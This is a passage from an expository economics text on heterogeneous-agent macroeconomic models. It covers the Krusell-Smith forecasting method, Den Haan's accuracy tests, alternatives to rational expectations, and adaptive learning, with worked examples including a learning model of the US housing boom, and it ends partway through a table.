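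The saving is easy to count. Take 200 individual states, two levels of productivity, and 20 values each for the interest rate and the wage. If the horizon is infinite and beliefs don't change, the date drops out, and the grid has

$$200\times2\times20\times20=160{,}000$$

points. A computer can store the value function in a little over one megabyte. The grid for the master equation needed $10^{199}$ points for the distribution alone.

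Even fewer points are enough in the Krusell-Smith economy, where the wage times the interest rate always equals $e^{2z}/4$. A household that knows this rule and the level of productivity can work out the wage from the interest rate, so it needs only 8,000 points. But the grid grows quickly with the number of prices. With four prices and 20 values for each, it would have 64 million points.

Agents can also base their forecasts on variables other than prices. Moll suggests that the share of households with mortgages might help forecast house prices. Each added variable becomes another argument of the value function, so the method stays easy to compute only if agents use few of them.

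### The population still sets the prices

The agents' problem is now small, but the economy still has a complete distribution of agents. In discrete time, a simulation goes through the same steps every period:

1. Today's distribution and shock determine prices, $p_t=P^*(m_t,z_t)$.
2. Each agent observes these prices and takes the action $\widehat\pi(x,z_t,p_t)$ that is best given its beliefs.
3. The distribution moves according to what the agents actually do, $m_{t+1}=\mathbf A^{\mathsf T}_{\pi,z_t}m_t$.
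4. Chance determines the next shock.

In the third step, the computer moves all 200 shares using the true transition probabilities. The agents' beliefs affect this step only through their actions.

In some models the first two steps have to happen together. If households choose their working hours, today's wage depends on those hours, which in turn depend on the wage. The computer then tries different wages until the hours households offer equal the hours firms want. This is the temporary equilibrium of the last section. Moll notes that computing one takes only slightly more work than computing the steady state of a model without common shocks, because prices don't have to match what agents had expected.

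The drawback of these simpler forecasts is that agents treat different populations as the same. For instance, agents who expect the price to stay at 1 are right in population B but wrong in population A. The economy can also do things that no agent thinks possible. If households believe that the interest rate always returns smoothly to 10%, they won't prepare for a financial crisis, but one may still happen.

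### The Krusell-Smith method

So far, the perceived process has come from nowhere. Krusell and Smith (1998), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, chose one that agrees closely with what happens in the model. Their households forecast the average amount of capital, $K$, and use it to work out prices. A typical forecasting rule is

$$\ln K_{t+1}=b_0+b_1z_t+b_2\ln K_t.$$

The method finds the coefficients by repeating a loop:

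1. Guess $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$.
2. Solve the household's problem on the assumption that the rule is true. The value function depends on the household's own state, productivity and $K$, so with 20 values of $K$ the grid has 8,000 points.
3. Simulate a large population of households that follow the resulting policy through a long random history of productivity, and record $K$ in every period.
4. Fit the rule to the recorded data by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible.
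5. If the new coefficients differ from the guess, adjust the guess and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, the rule that households believe is also the rule that best fits the data their actions produce. If the fit is poor, one can add another statistic, such as the variance of wealth, and run the loop again.

In the standard economy, the rule fits very closely. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the rule accounts for. *Accuracy of models with heterogeneous agents* (Den Haan, 2010) reports a regression for a Krusell-Smith economy with an $R^2$ of 0.999997. Krusell and Smith called this close fit "approximate aggregation", meaning that average wealth is almost enough to predict its own future.

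This is because most households' saving rules are nearly linear, and linear rules make the rest of the distribution irrelevant. The rules bend near the debt limit, but few households are there, and they own very little of the capital.

### What the fit measures

Den Haan (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion*, argued that $R^2$ is an inadequate test of such a rule, however close to one it is. He took the fitted rule, deliberately changed the coefficient on past capital, and adjusted the constant so that the errors still averaged zero. He then computed how much capital would fluctuate if the altered rule were true:

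| Coefficient on past capital | $R^2$ | Implied standard deviation of log capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 (fitted) | 0.999997 | 2.48% |
| 0.954 | 0.9999 | 2.17% |
| 0.932 | 0.999 | 1.74% |
| 0.864 | 0.99 | 1.13% |

The rule has an $R^2$ of 0.99 but implies less than half the true fluctuations in capital.

Changing the coefficient by $\delta$ adds an error of $\delta$ times the deviation of log capital from its mean. The variance of this error is $\delta^2$ times the variance of log capital, so $R^2$ falls by $\delta^2$. A change of 0.1 lowers $R^2$ by only 0.01, but the coefficient also determines how long the effects of a shock last. Half of the effect on capital remains after 19 periods when the coefficient is 0.964, but after fewer than five when it is 0.864.

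A coefficient of exactly 1 would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.9987, although capital would then drift without limit.

Each prediction in the regression starts from the previous period's true capital stock, so errors never build up. To forecast capital 30 years ahead, a household planning for retirement has to apply the rule repeatedly to its own forecasts, so its errors can build up.

Den Haan's replacement test uses the forecasting rule as a household would. The computer simulates the full population once, then generates a second series for capital from the rule alone, with the same initial value and productivity shocks, without correcting it with the simulated population. The test reports the largest gap between the two capital series.

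He showed how the tests differ using artificial data whose true law he knew. The series had a standard deviation of 2.5%, and the forecasting rule left out one term of the true law. In every simulation $R^2$ was at least 0.9995, but the largest error was at least 0.83%. When the missing term was more important, $R^2$ never fell below 0.994, but the largest error was at least 3.34%, more than a typical fluctuation.

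The Krusell-Smith rule passes the stricter test in its original setting, where Den Haan's slides report a largest error of 0.114%. Den Haan also credits Krusell and Smith with going beyond $R^2$ by checking forecasts 100 periods ahead, which he found to be as powerful as his own test. The criticism therefore applies mainly to later users of the method who report only $R^2$.

It matters most in economies with rare crises. Suppose an economist observes the double-well economy from the section on solvers, with $\sigma=0.4$, 100 times per unit of time, and fits the best linear rule for predicting each observation from the one before. The rule has an $R^2$ of about 0.998. In a crisis, it implies that the expected gap to the long-run average halves in about 8 units of time, but it actually takes about 42. Observing the economy more often would push $R^2$ closer to 1 without improving the rule.

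### Forecasting averages or forecasting prices

The Krusell-Smith method approximates the rational expectations equilibrium with little computation if its forecasting rule is very accurate. If the rule isn't very accurate, the method can still describe households that have limited information and use it sensibly.

Moll doubts the second reading. He finds it hard to believe that people predict interest rates by predicting the mean and variance of the wealth distribution, and knows of no evidence that they do. He prefers a variant, used by several economists, in which households forecast the prices themselves.

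In the basic Krusell-Smith economy, the two versions are almost the same. Capital and labour each receive half of output, so $rK=wL$. With $L=1$,

$$K=\frac wr.$$

A household that sees a wage of 2.5 and an interest rate of 10% can deduce that average capital is 25. The rule for capital is therefore also a rule for prices:

$$\ln\frac{w_{t+1}}{r_{t+1}}=b_0+b_1z_t+b_2\ln\frac{w_t}{r_t}.$$

Productivity and one price determine the other price, because $r_tw_t=e^{2z_t}/4$. A household can follow this rule without knowing what average capital is, and its forecasts will be exactly as good. So Moll's objection to averages concerns only how economists describe the household and doesn't change what the household does.

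A household needs both prices, or one price and productivity, to work out the capital stock. An interest rate of 10% can occur with normal productivity and a capital stock of 25, or with productivity 10% above normal and a capital stock of 30.25. The household can tell these cases apart by the wage, which is 2.5 in the first and about 3.03 in the second. If it looked only at the interest rate, it would confuse an economy short of capital with one that is unusually productive.

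The versions differ more in richer models. If people buy houses, average wealth doesn't determine even the current price of a house. Households that forecast average wealth need a second rule to turn wealth into house prices, and errors in the two rules add up, while households that forecast house prices directly need only one rule. That rule may be less accurate than one that uses more information about the population, and Den Haan's test can measure by how much.

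### What should limit the choice of beliefs?

Once an economist is free to choose agents' beliefs, a model can explain almost anything. For example, any average price of Muth's crop can result from some belief among the farmers. The economist Thomas Sargent called this problem the "wilderness" of non-rational expectations.

Moll proposes three criteria for any replacement. The first is computational tractability, which means that agents' value functions must have far fewer arguments than in the master equation. The second is consistency with evidence on what people expect, how their expectations affect their choices, and how prices actually move. For instance, people's expectations differ widely in surveys, so a model should let beliefs differ between agents. A model that already tracks a distribution of wealth can also track a distribution of beliefs.

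The third criterion is that beliefs respond to what happens in the model, and it has two parts. In a stable environment with a long record of prices, beliefs should be approximately right:

$$\big\|\mathbb P(p\mid\cdot)-\mathbb P^{\text{obj}}(p\mid\cdot)\big\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathbb P$ contains the agents' probabilities for prices, $\mathbb P^{\text{obj}}$ contains the true ones, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Rational expectations is the case $\varepsilon=0$. In unfamiliar conditions, such as a pandemic, Moll allows larger errors but says beliefs should still react to events, especially changes in policy.

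The formula doesn't specify how to measure the distance. Moll suggests using the loss that the errors cause. By that measure, the agents in the last section's worked example who expected the population not to move were nearly rational, because a correct forecast would have cut the costs of any one of them by only about 1.3%. The same error in the average price can be harmless to a household with little wealth and disastrous to one with a large mortgage, so a measure based on losses needs a model of who makes which mistakes.

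### Why beliefs must respond to policy

The third criterion goes back to a 1976 argument by Robert Lucas, now called the Lucas critique. People's forecasting habits depend on the policies they have lived under, so an economist who estimates those habits and assumes they will stay the same under a new policy will predict its effects wrongly.

Muth's farmers illustrate this. Let demand be $-p$ and supply $p^e+u$, where $p^e$ is the expected price and $u$ the weather shock. For many years the price averages its normal level of 0, and farmers expect 0. Any economist who studies the data will conclude that farmers always expect the normal price and are right to do so.

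Now the government starts a permanent programme that buys one unit of the crop every year. Demand becomes $1-p$, and the price is

$$p=1-p^e-u.$$

If farmers still expect 0, they plant as much as before, and the price averages 1 every year. An economist who relied on the old forecasting rule, which described farmers' expectations perfectly before the policy changed, would tell the government that its programme will raise the price by 1 and won't raise production. If farmers instead understand the programme, they expect ½, production rises by ½, and the price averages ½. The economist's predicted price rise is then twice the true one, and the prediction for production is wrong by ½.

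To satisfy Moll's third criterion, farmers' beliefs must start to change when the price is one unit higher than expected year after year, but they need not jump to ½ at once.

A fixed perceived process for prices, like the interest rate that always returns to 10%, fails this test. The Krusell-Smith method does better, because an economist can rerun the loop under the new policy and get new coefficients. If the government taxes capital, the simulated households save less and the fitted rule changes. But the method gives only the rule that households use once they have adjusted to the tax. In the first years after the reform, real households have data only from the old regime, and the method doesn't show how they would find the new rule.

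### Distorting the rational forecast

Economists already have popular models of systematic errors in expectations. Moll argues that two of them fail his first criterion in their standard form.

One is diagnostic expectations, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed. People exaggerate the outcomes that recent news has made more likely:

$$\mathbb P^\theta(p\mid D)\propto\mathbb P^{RE}(p\mid D)\left[\frac{\mathbb P^{RE}(p\mid D)}{\mathbb P^{RE}(p\mid -D)}\right]^\theta.$$

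$D$ is the news, $-D$ is a comparison situation without it, $\mathbb P^{RE}$ is the rational probability, and $\theta\ge0$ is the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose good news raises the rational probability of high prices from 50% to 60%. With $\theta=1$, the weight on high prices is $0.6\times0.6/0.5=0.72$ and the weight on low prices is $0.4\times0.4/0.5=0.32$. Dividing 0.72 by the sum of the two weights gives a 69% probability of high prices.

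The other is Xavier Gabaix's cognitive discounting, in which people move the rational forecast towards a default value $\bar p$, such as the long-run average:

$$\widetilde{\mathbb E}[p]=\bar p+\bar m\,\mathbb E^{RE}[p-\bar p],\qquad 0\le\bar m\le1.$$

If the default interest rate is 10%, the rational forecast is 8% and $\bar m=0.8$, people expect 8.4%.

Both formulas need the rational forecast as an input, the 60% to compute the 69% and the 8% to compute the 8.4%. In a model with common shocks and a distribution of agents, those rational forecasts depend on the whole distribution. They also have to be correct for an economy in which people act on distorted forecasts, so you can't get them by solving the standard master equation. The modified model is at least as hard to solve as the original, and so are models in which agents have limited information but use it perfectly rationally.

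Supporters can reply that these models describe the result of a mental process, such as selective memory, and don't assume that people work out the rational forecast first. This answers the complaint that the models are psychologically unrealistic, but economists still have to compute the rational forecast to run them. Doing so takes little computation in linearised models, which much of the research on expectations uses.

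Moll also mentions a simple repair, which is to apply either formula to some other forecast. A household could start from the rule for $w/r$ above and exaggerate or discount the rule's predictions. The household's value function would then stay small, and its errors would have the pattern that the psychological theories describe. The economist would still have to justify the starting rule.

### How closely must beliefs fit outcomes?

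Economists have defined several kinds of equilibrium between arbitrary beliefs and rational expectations. Moll arranges them by how much agreement they require between what agents believe and what happens. The examples use farmers and savers:

| Equilibrium | Requirement on beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | None, as long as the model specifies them | Savers are certain every day that the interest rate will never change, and every day it does |
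| Internally rational | One consistent set of probabilities for all future prices | Savers believe that the interest rate moves up or down at random, and make the best lifetime plan given that belief |
| Self-confirming | Agreement with what agents observe | Farmers wrongly think that the price would collapse if the government stopped buying, and it never stops |
| Restricted perceptions | The best-fitting version of a model that is too simple to be true | Bad weather tends to persist, but farmers always forecast the long-run average price |
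| Rational expectations | Agreement with the true probabilities | Farmers use last year's weather in the correct way to forecast this year's price |

In all five cases, agents do the best they can given their beliefs, and markets clear. Savers in the first two rows expect tomorrow's interest rate to equal today's on average, but those in the second row regard a change as possible and save with that risk in mind. Klaus Adam and Albert Marcet, who proposed internal rationality, wanted agents' choices to follow from a complete plan under well-defined beliefs. Taking a formula that is valid under rational expectations and replacing its expectation with another one can produce inconsistent behaviour. Solving an HJB equation with the agents' own beliefs avoids this.

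Each equilibrium in the table is a special case of those above it, except that rational expectations is not a special case of restricted perceptions. These two are separate kinds of self-confirming equilibrium, because a model that is too simple to be true can't give the true probabilities. Moll adds another kind, the consistent expectations equilibrium, in which agents forecast each price from its own past values, and the correlations they expect between successive prices must match the actual ones.

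The farmers in the fourth row show how beliefs can fit the data and still be wrong. Suppose that supply and demand again respond equally strongly to prices, that there is no government programme, and that half of any weather shock carries over to the next year. The price then averages 0 over the long run, so 0 is the best constant forecast, and it is the one the farmers use. But after a year with a shock of 2, the expected shock is 1, and the price will average $-1$. With rational expectations, farmers would forecast $-½$ and plant less, and the price would average exactly $-½$. The constant forecast is therefore correct on average, but its errors are predictable almost every year, and the farmers don't notice because their model leaves out the weather.

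The Krusell-Smith households are in the same position, because they use the best-fitting version of a rule that leaves out everything about the distribution except its average. In the basic economy, though, their forecast errors are tiny. Moll considers restricted perceptions a natural equilibrium concept for models with many different agents. A forecasting rule has to leave out most of the distribution to make the agents' problem small, so even agents who fit it to unlimited data will generally have restricted perceptions rather than rational expectations.

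## Can agents learn how prices move from past prices?

In the Krusell-Smith method, households know the best-fitting forecasting rule from the first day, because the economist has simulated the economy many times to find it. Real households have only the prices they have seen so far. In adaptive learning, agents start with a forecasting rule with unknown coefficients, which they estimate from past prices and revise when a new price arrives. Their forecasts affect their actions, which in turn affect the prices they learn from.

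### Learning a single price

Muth's farmers show how this can go right or wrong. Let demand be $-p$ and supply $2p^e$, with no weather shocks. The price is then

$$p=-2p^e,$$

and the rational forecast is 0. Suppose the farmers start by expecting a price of 1. What they expect in later years depends on how they use past prices:

| Forecasting rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
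| Copy last year's price | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 |
| Average all past prices | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move halfway to last year's price | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |

Farmers who use last year's price as their forecast overreact every year, and their forecast error doubles each time. If they instead forecast the average of past prices, they see a price of −2 in the first year and 4 in the second, so they expect 1 in the third. The third price is −2, which brings the average to 0. This is the rational forecast, so their forecast stays at 0 from then on.

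All these rules have the same form. If $b_t$ is the forecast for year $t$ and $g_t$ is the weight on the latest surprise, then

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+g_t\,(p_t-b_t).$$

Copying sets $g_t=1$, and averaging sets $g_t=1/t$, so each new price counts for less than the one before. In this market $p_t=-2b_t$, which gives

$$b_{t+1}=(1-3g_t)\,b_t.$$

A constant weight $g$ makes the forecast converge to 0 if $1-3g$ lies between −1 and 1, that is, if $g$ is between 0 and 2/3. At $g=2/3$ the forecast alternates between 1 and −1 for ever, and at $g=1/3$ it reaches 0 in one step. With averaging, the multipliers are −2, then −½, then 0 in the third year. (Averaging reaches exactly 0 only because the supply slope is a whole number. With a slope of 1.5, the forecast would be about 0.002 after ten years and would never quite reach 0.)

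### Expectational stability

Whether averages settle depends on how the actual price responds to beliefs. Suppose farmers believe that the price averages $a$. It will then actually average $T(a)=-2a$. Rational expectations is a fixed point of this map, a belief for which $T(a)=a$. When the weights are small, the belief moves almost smoothly, following

$$\frac{da}{d\tau}=T(a)-a=-3a,$$

where $\tau$ measures the sum of the weights so far. The fixed point is stable if the slope of $T$ is less than 1. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja called this condition expectational stability. With several coefficients, as Rawat explains, every eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes must have a real part below 1.

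Copying has a stricter requirement, that the slope lie between −1 and 1. A slope of −2 meets the requirement for averaging but not for copying, because averaging dampens any overreaction once the weights are small enough.

Averaging past prices can't help when the price moves more than one-for-one with the expected price. If speculators push an asset's price to 1.2 times what they expect, the slope is 1.2. Speculators who start by expecting 1 and then forecast with the average of all past prices will see every price exceed their forecast, and after a thousand periods they will expect more than 4.

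When a model has several rational expectations equilibria, expectational stability can rule some of them out. Moll notes that Thomas Sargent had reservations about adaptive learning as a description of how people learn in real time but liked it as a way to rule out equilibria.

### Learning from noisy prices

Weather shocks make the price $p_t=-2b_t-u_t$, so each price is now a noisy signal. Mathematicians call a rule that keeps adjusting an estimate towards noisy observations a stochastic approximation method. One of the standard conditions for convergence concerns the weights:

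$$\sum_{t}g_t=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t g_t^2<\infty.$$

The first part lets the estimate move as far as it needs to from any starting point. Weights of $1/t^2$ don't satisfy it. With those weights, farmers who started at 1 would get stuck near −0.14, even without weather. The second part makes the weights shrink fast enough for the noise to average out, which rules out a constant weight. Weights of $1/t$ satisfy both parts.

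If the weather persists, so that $u_t=\rho u_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, last year's weather helps to forecast this year's price. Farmers can then use the rule

$$p_t=\theta_0+\theta_1u_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

and estimate both coefficients by least squares. They don't need to store all the old data. With $x_{t-1}=(1,u_{t-1})$, the estimates follow

$$R_t=R_{t-1}+\tfrac1t\big(x_{t-1}x_{t-1}^{\mathsf T}-R_{t-1}\big),\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\tfrac1tR_t^{-1}x_{t-1}\big(p_t-\theta_{t-1}^{\mathsf T}x_{t-1}\big).$$

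The last bracket is the forecast error, and $R_t$ measures how much the weather has varied, which determines how far an error should move each coefficient. Economists call this recursive least squares.

If farmers believe the coefficients are $(\theta_0,\theta_1)$, prices actually follow $(-2\theta_0,\,-2\theta_1-\rho)$. When half of each shock carries over ($\rho=\tfrac12$), the fixed point is $\theta_0=0$ and $\theta_1=-\tfrac16$, which is the rational forecast. It is stable because both slopes of the map from believed to actual coefficients are $-2$.

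Margaret Bray studied this kind of learning in 1982. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* uses her model to illustrate "the temporary irrationality of adaptive forecasting rules" and how those rules may eventually become rational. According to Moll, Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent (in 1989) and Michael Woodford used stochastic approximation to prove that least-squares learning converges to rational expectations under certain conditions, though the results can be fragile.

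### How much weight should new prices get?

Shrinking weights suit the theorems better, but they work badly when the economy changes. In the last section's example, a government programme changed the price equation to $p=1-p^e-u$ and raised the rational forecast from 0 to ½.

Suppose farmers have 50 years of prices from before the programme, with an average of 0. If they keep averaging all past prices, their forecast will typically take about 20 years to get halfway to ½ and more than a century to get 90% of the way. With a constant weight of 0.2, it gets 90% of the way in five years.

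With a constant weight, the forecast keeps fluctuating around ½ because it reacts to the weather. When the weight is 0.2, the forecast's standard deviation is a quarter of that of the weather shocks. Farmers have to choose between ignoring noise and noticing change, and the better choice depends on how often the economy changes.

Agents who learn a single average with a constant weight have the "adaptive expectations" that Lucas and Prescott rejected. With a weight of 0.2, their estimate puts 20% on the latest price, 16% on the one before, 12.8% on the one before that, and so on. Lucas and Prescott's objection is weaker when agents learn the coefficients of a richer rule, which can capture regular movements in prices.

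### Learning in a mean field game

Moll and Ryzhik apply the same idea to games in which the population affects rewards only through prices. The drift $\mu_p(p,\theta)$ and the size of the shocks $\sigma_p(p,\theta)$ in the agents' perceived law of motion for prices now depend on a vector of parameters $\theta$, and possibly on the common shock $Z$. A household might believe that the interest rate returns to $\theta_0$ at the rate $\theta_1$, so that $\mu_p=\theta_1(\theta_0-p)$. In the last section, the household always believed that $\theta_0$ was 10% and $\theta_1$ was one tenth per year, but now it estimates both.

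Agents solve the small HJB equation from the last section with $\theta$ held fixed, which gives them a policy $\widehat\pi(x,z,p,t;\theta)$. The economy then moves forward according to

$$\begin{aligned}
p_t&=P^*(m_t,Z_t), &\pi(x,t)&=\widehat\pi(x,Z_t,p_t,t;\theta_t),\\
\partial_tm_t&=\mathcal A^*_{\pi,Z_t}m_t, &dZ_t&=\sqrt{2\beta}\,dW_t,\\
\dot\theta_t&=L(p_t,\theta_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The function $L$ is the updating rule. If agents expect prices to stay at an average level $\widehat p$, averaging all past prices gives $L=(p-\widehat p)/t$, and using a constant weight $\alpha$ gives $L=\alpha(p-\widehat p)$.

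In discrete time, a simulation repeats the following steps:

1. Solve the agents' problem with today's $\theta_t$, treating it as fixed for ever.
2. Run one period as in the last section: find today's prices, let agents act on them, move the distribution and draw the next common shock.
3. Use today's prices to update $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, and return to step 1.

Agents see today's price before they act, so their beliefs concern only future prices. Their forecasts still affect today's price by changing how much they save or spend. If agents also used today's price to update $\theta$ before acting, the price and the belief would depend on each other, and step 2 would have to solve for both at once. Updating $\theta$ at the end of the period avoids this.

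Learning agents refit the rule every period without returning to the beginning as the Krusell-Smith loop does, so $\theta$ varies over time. Moll thinks this variation makes learning models more likely to produce booms and busts.

### Solving only for the beliefs that occur

The value function now depends on $\theta$ as well as on prices, which could make the problem large again. A linear rule for two prices might have six coefficients. If each can take ten values, there are a million possible values of $\theta$, and each would need its own copy of the 160,000-point grid from the last section.

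But $\theta$ is a fixed number in the HJB equation, which contains no derivative with respect to it, so the solution for one value of $\theta$ doesn't depend on the solution for any other. Moll and Ryzhik point out that one can solve the equation for $\theta_0$, update $\theta$, and solve again, without ever solving it for values that don't occur. A simulation of 1,000 years with yearly updates needs at most 1,000 solutions instead of a million, and each computation can start from the previous solution, which will usually be close.

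Learning may still take more computation than it seems to, because each simulated history leads to different beliefs, so the household's problem must also be solved again for each history. The Krusell-Smith loop solves that problem only once per round, so a loop that settles after 30 rounds needs 30 solutions. However, a simulation with learning can run without anything converging first, and it describes the years after a reform, when households haven't yet found the new rule.

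**Internalised learning.** The agents revise $\theta$ every period but plan as if they will never revise it again. Economists call this "anticipated utility", a term from David Kreps. *Slow Learning* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen, 2026) observes that such agents treat their coefficients as certain when they act but as uncertain when they update them.

Moll and Ryzhik also give the equation for agents who know that they will learn. It has the extra term

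$$L(p,\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\widehat U,$$

which measures how the value changes when beliefs do. A family that expects house prices to rise, but knows that next year's prices may change its mind, may have a reason to wait before it buys. The new term links each value of $\theta$ to its neighbours, so the equations need solving together. In the example above, the grid would have 160 billion points. The saving from visiting only the beliefs that occur disappears, which helps explain why much of the learning literature uses anticipated utility.

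**Differing beliefs.** Agents can also have different values of $\theta$. Their HJB equation stays the same, but the model has to follow the joint distribution $m(x,\theta,t)$ of states and beliefs:

$$\partial_tm=\mathcal A^*_\pi m-\mathrm{div}_\theta\big(L(p_t,x,\theta)\,m\big).$$

The new term moves agents between beliefs as they learn, just as the policy moves them between states. With 200 individual states and ten possible beliefs, we must track the share of agents in each of 2,000 combinations and find a solution for every belief that some agent holds.

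Differences in starting beliefs don't last if everybody learns in the same way from the same prices. With a constant weight of 0.1 per year on a single average price, the gap between any two agents' beliefs halves every seven years. Disagreement lasts only if agents learn from different experiences, which is why Moll and Ryzhik let $L$ depend on the agent's own state $x$. Jacobson (2026), in *Price-Segmented Beliefs and the U.S. Housing Boom*, reports evidence consistent with such differences. During the 2000s boom, expected capital gains in several metropolitan areas were higher for cheaper houses, whose buyers tend to be more sensitive to credit conditions.

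### Learning a rule that can't be right

The farmers who learned about the weather could reach rational expectations because their rule included the truth as a special case. In a mean field game with common shocks, a simple price rule leaves out most of the distribution, so agents who learn with such a rule can at best reach the restricted perceptions equilibrium from the last section.

Muth's market shows what this does to learning. Let supply and demand respond equally strongly again, without the government programme, and let half of each weather shock carry over to the next year. Farmers ignore the weather and forecast each price as $\theta$ times the last one. The actual price is then

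$$p_t=-\theta p_{t-1}-u_t.$$

A farmer who fits the rule to a very long record of these prices will find the coefficient

$$T(\theta)=\frac{\tfrac12-\theta}{1-\tfrac12\theta}.$$

The fixed point is $\theta=2-\sqrt3\approx0.268$. If farmers use this coefficient, the actual correlation between successive prices is also 0.268. The slope of $T$ at this point is −1, so farmers who re-estimate with shrinking weights settle at it.

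The Krusell-Smith loop can fail in the same market. Starting from $\theta=0$, a long simulation gives a coefficient of ½, and simulating again with ½ gives 0, so the loop alternates between them forever. If the economist moves the guess only halfway to the new coefficient each time, the guess goes from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.268.

At the fixed point, the farmers' rule is the best of its kind, but a single farmer could do better by using the last two prices, which together reveal last year's weather. This farmer's squared forecast errors would be about 2% smaller on average. If everybody switched to the last two prices, however, the price would depend on the last three. No rule with a fixed number of past prices is exactly right here, because when everybody uses it, the price depends on one more past price than the rule includes. This simplification does the farmers little harm, but they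 would never discover it from more data unless they tried a different kind of rule.

Rawat describes a general version of this result, from work by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. When none of the models people consider is true, they come to believe the one that best fits the data they see, and those data depend on their own behaviour. They can settle on a wrong model and a poor policy, and more data from the same behaviour won't correct either.

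In a mean field game, $T(\theta)$ has no formula, so computing it requires simulating the economy with agents who believe $\theta$ and fitting the rule to the resulting prices. The convergence argument also becomes harder, because it treats beliefs as moving so slowly that the economy settles into its long-run pattern for each $\theta$ along the way. In the double-well economy, normal times can last longer than a household's experience, so agents will usually estimate a rule for one valley and then find it badly wrong after a crisis begins.

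Moll and Ryzhik propose the learning system but do not prove that $\theta$ converges. Recent research on convergence mainly studies models with a single type of household, so the evidence for economies with a full distribution of households comes from particular models and simulations.

### Learning in the Krusell-Smith economy

In the Krusell-Smith economy, a rule for the total capital stock is also a rule for prices. Giusto (2014), in *Adaptive learning and distributional dynamics in an incomplete markets model*, let households learn this rule and found that the equilibrium is stable under least-squares learning, although the rule is slightly misspecified.

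Learning had larger effects on inequality. In a working-paper version of Giusto's *Adaptive Learning In An Incomplete Markets Model*, a calibrated learning process raised the Gini coefficient by 8.9% for income and 8.8% for wealth over 28 years. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one household has everything, so an 8.9% increase would take it from 0.40 to about 0.44. Inequality changes because errors about future capital have opposite effects on the consumption of capital-rich and capital-poor households. Giusto concluded that learning brings the model closer to the actual US distribution of income. Similar models with rational expectations usually produce too little inequality, but other features of an economy could also close the gap, so the better fit doesn't show that real households learn in this way.

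Li and McGough (2022) simplify the household's problem in a different way. Their households forecast the "shadow price" of their savings, which is how much a little more wealth will be worth to them, or the slope $\partial_au$ in the household's HJB equation. They make this forecast rationally when there are no common shocks, and learn how to adjust it when there are. The work is preliminary, but in its simulations the economy came to fluctuate around a point near its restricted perceptions equilibrium, as the theory would suggest.

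### Learning and the US housing boom

US house prices rose by about 35% between 1997 and their peak in the 2000s. In *Beliefs, Aggregate Risk, and the U.S. Housing Boom*, Jacobson (2025) asked whether learning could explain this rise. The model's households differ in age, income and wealth. They rent or buy, take out mortgages and sometimes default. The interest rate is set abroad, so the house price is the only price they must learn to forecast. Each period lasts two years.

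Households use the rule

$$\log p_{t+1}=a_0+a_1\log p_t,$$

with separate coefficients for each combination of economic conditions now and in the next period. After each forecast error $e$, they add $g\,e$ to $a_0$ and $g\,e$ times the earlier log price to $a_1$. This is a simpler version of recursive least squares that leaves out the matrix $R_t$. Jacobson solves the households' problem once on a grid of future prices, which allows the coefficients to change during the simulation without a new solution each time.

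In the simulation, incomes rise in 1999 and credit becomes easier in 2001. The largest permitted mortgage, for example, rises from 95% to 110% of a house's value. Households know that credit has changed but don't know how this will affect house prices, so they begin with the coefficients that were correct before the boom.

With starting coefficients of −0.102 and 0.838 and a weight of 0.508, a boom can feed itself. Suppose households forecast that the price will equal its pre-boom average, but it comes in 1% higher and stays there. With the old coefficients, they would expect it to fall to 0.8% above the average in the next period, but with the revised ones, they expect it to rise to 1.5% above. So they want to buy now, which pushes up the price and produces another positive surprise.

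In the model, house prices peak 28% above their pre-boom level. Without learning, the shocks to income and credit raise prices only slightly. Looser credit affects few households, and those who become owners mostly buy homes the same size as the ones they rented. Credit therefore matters in the model mainly because it sets off the unexpected price changes.

Jacobson compared learning with another explanation, in which households become optimistic because they expect the taste for housing to increase:

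| Statistic for 1999–2007, as a share of its value in the data | Learning | Optimism from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of house prices | 89% | 115% |
| Correlation between successive prices | 96% | 39% |

Learning makes the price climb for years, as it did in the data, whereas optimism from outside the model makes it jump in a single period.

The two explanations also imply different effects of policy. With learning, higher interest rates or tighter borrowing limits reduce or eliminate the boom, because weaker demand means smaller surprises and less optimism. Beliefs therefore respond to policy, as the Lucas critique requires, without the economist having to re-estimate the rule. When optimism comes from outside the model, the same policies have little effect on house prices.

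A larger weight on new information produces a larger boom, so the choice of weight matters a great deal. Jacobson chose it so that the model's forecast errors matched those in a consumer survey. The survey has asked directly about expected house prices only since 2007, so Jacobson reconstructed earlier expectations from answers about whether it was a good time to sell, which have a correlation of 0.92 with answers to the later question. The resulting weight, about 0.3 per year, is much larger than the 0.03 to 0.06 used in other studies of learning about housing. But those studies often model learning about price growth instead of the coefficients of a price rule. Jacobson also obtained a similar boom with weights that shrink over time.

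### How long does learning take?

Convergence is of little use if it takes longer than anyone's lifetime. Christiano and colleagues work out the speed of learning in models without random shocks when the weights shrink like $1/t$. If $b$ is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes of $T$, the gap between beliefs and rational expectations shrinks roughly like

$$t^{\,b-1}.$$

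The condition $b<1$ is called expectational stability, and $b$ also measures how self-fulfilling beliefs are. In the market with the government programme, $b=-1$, so the gap shrinks like $1/t^2$. If $b=0.84$, a belief that is wrong by 1 leads to an outcome that is wrong by 0.84 in the same direction, so people see an error of only 0.16 and correct their belief slowly.

Christiano and colleagues apply this to New Keynesian models, which central banks use to study inflation and interest rates. In these models, firms and workers can change their prices and wages only from time to time. People already know how the economy responds to its own past, and have to learn only the average levels of consumption, inflation and wages. The time they need to close two thirds of the gap depends heavily on the model:

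| Model | $b$ | Quarters needed, by the formula | Quarters needed, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, flexible wages | 0.26 | 5 | 6 |
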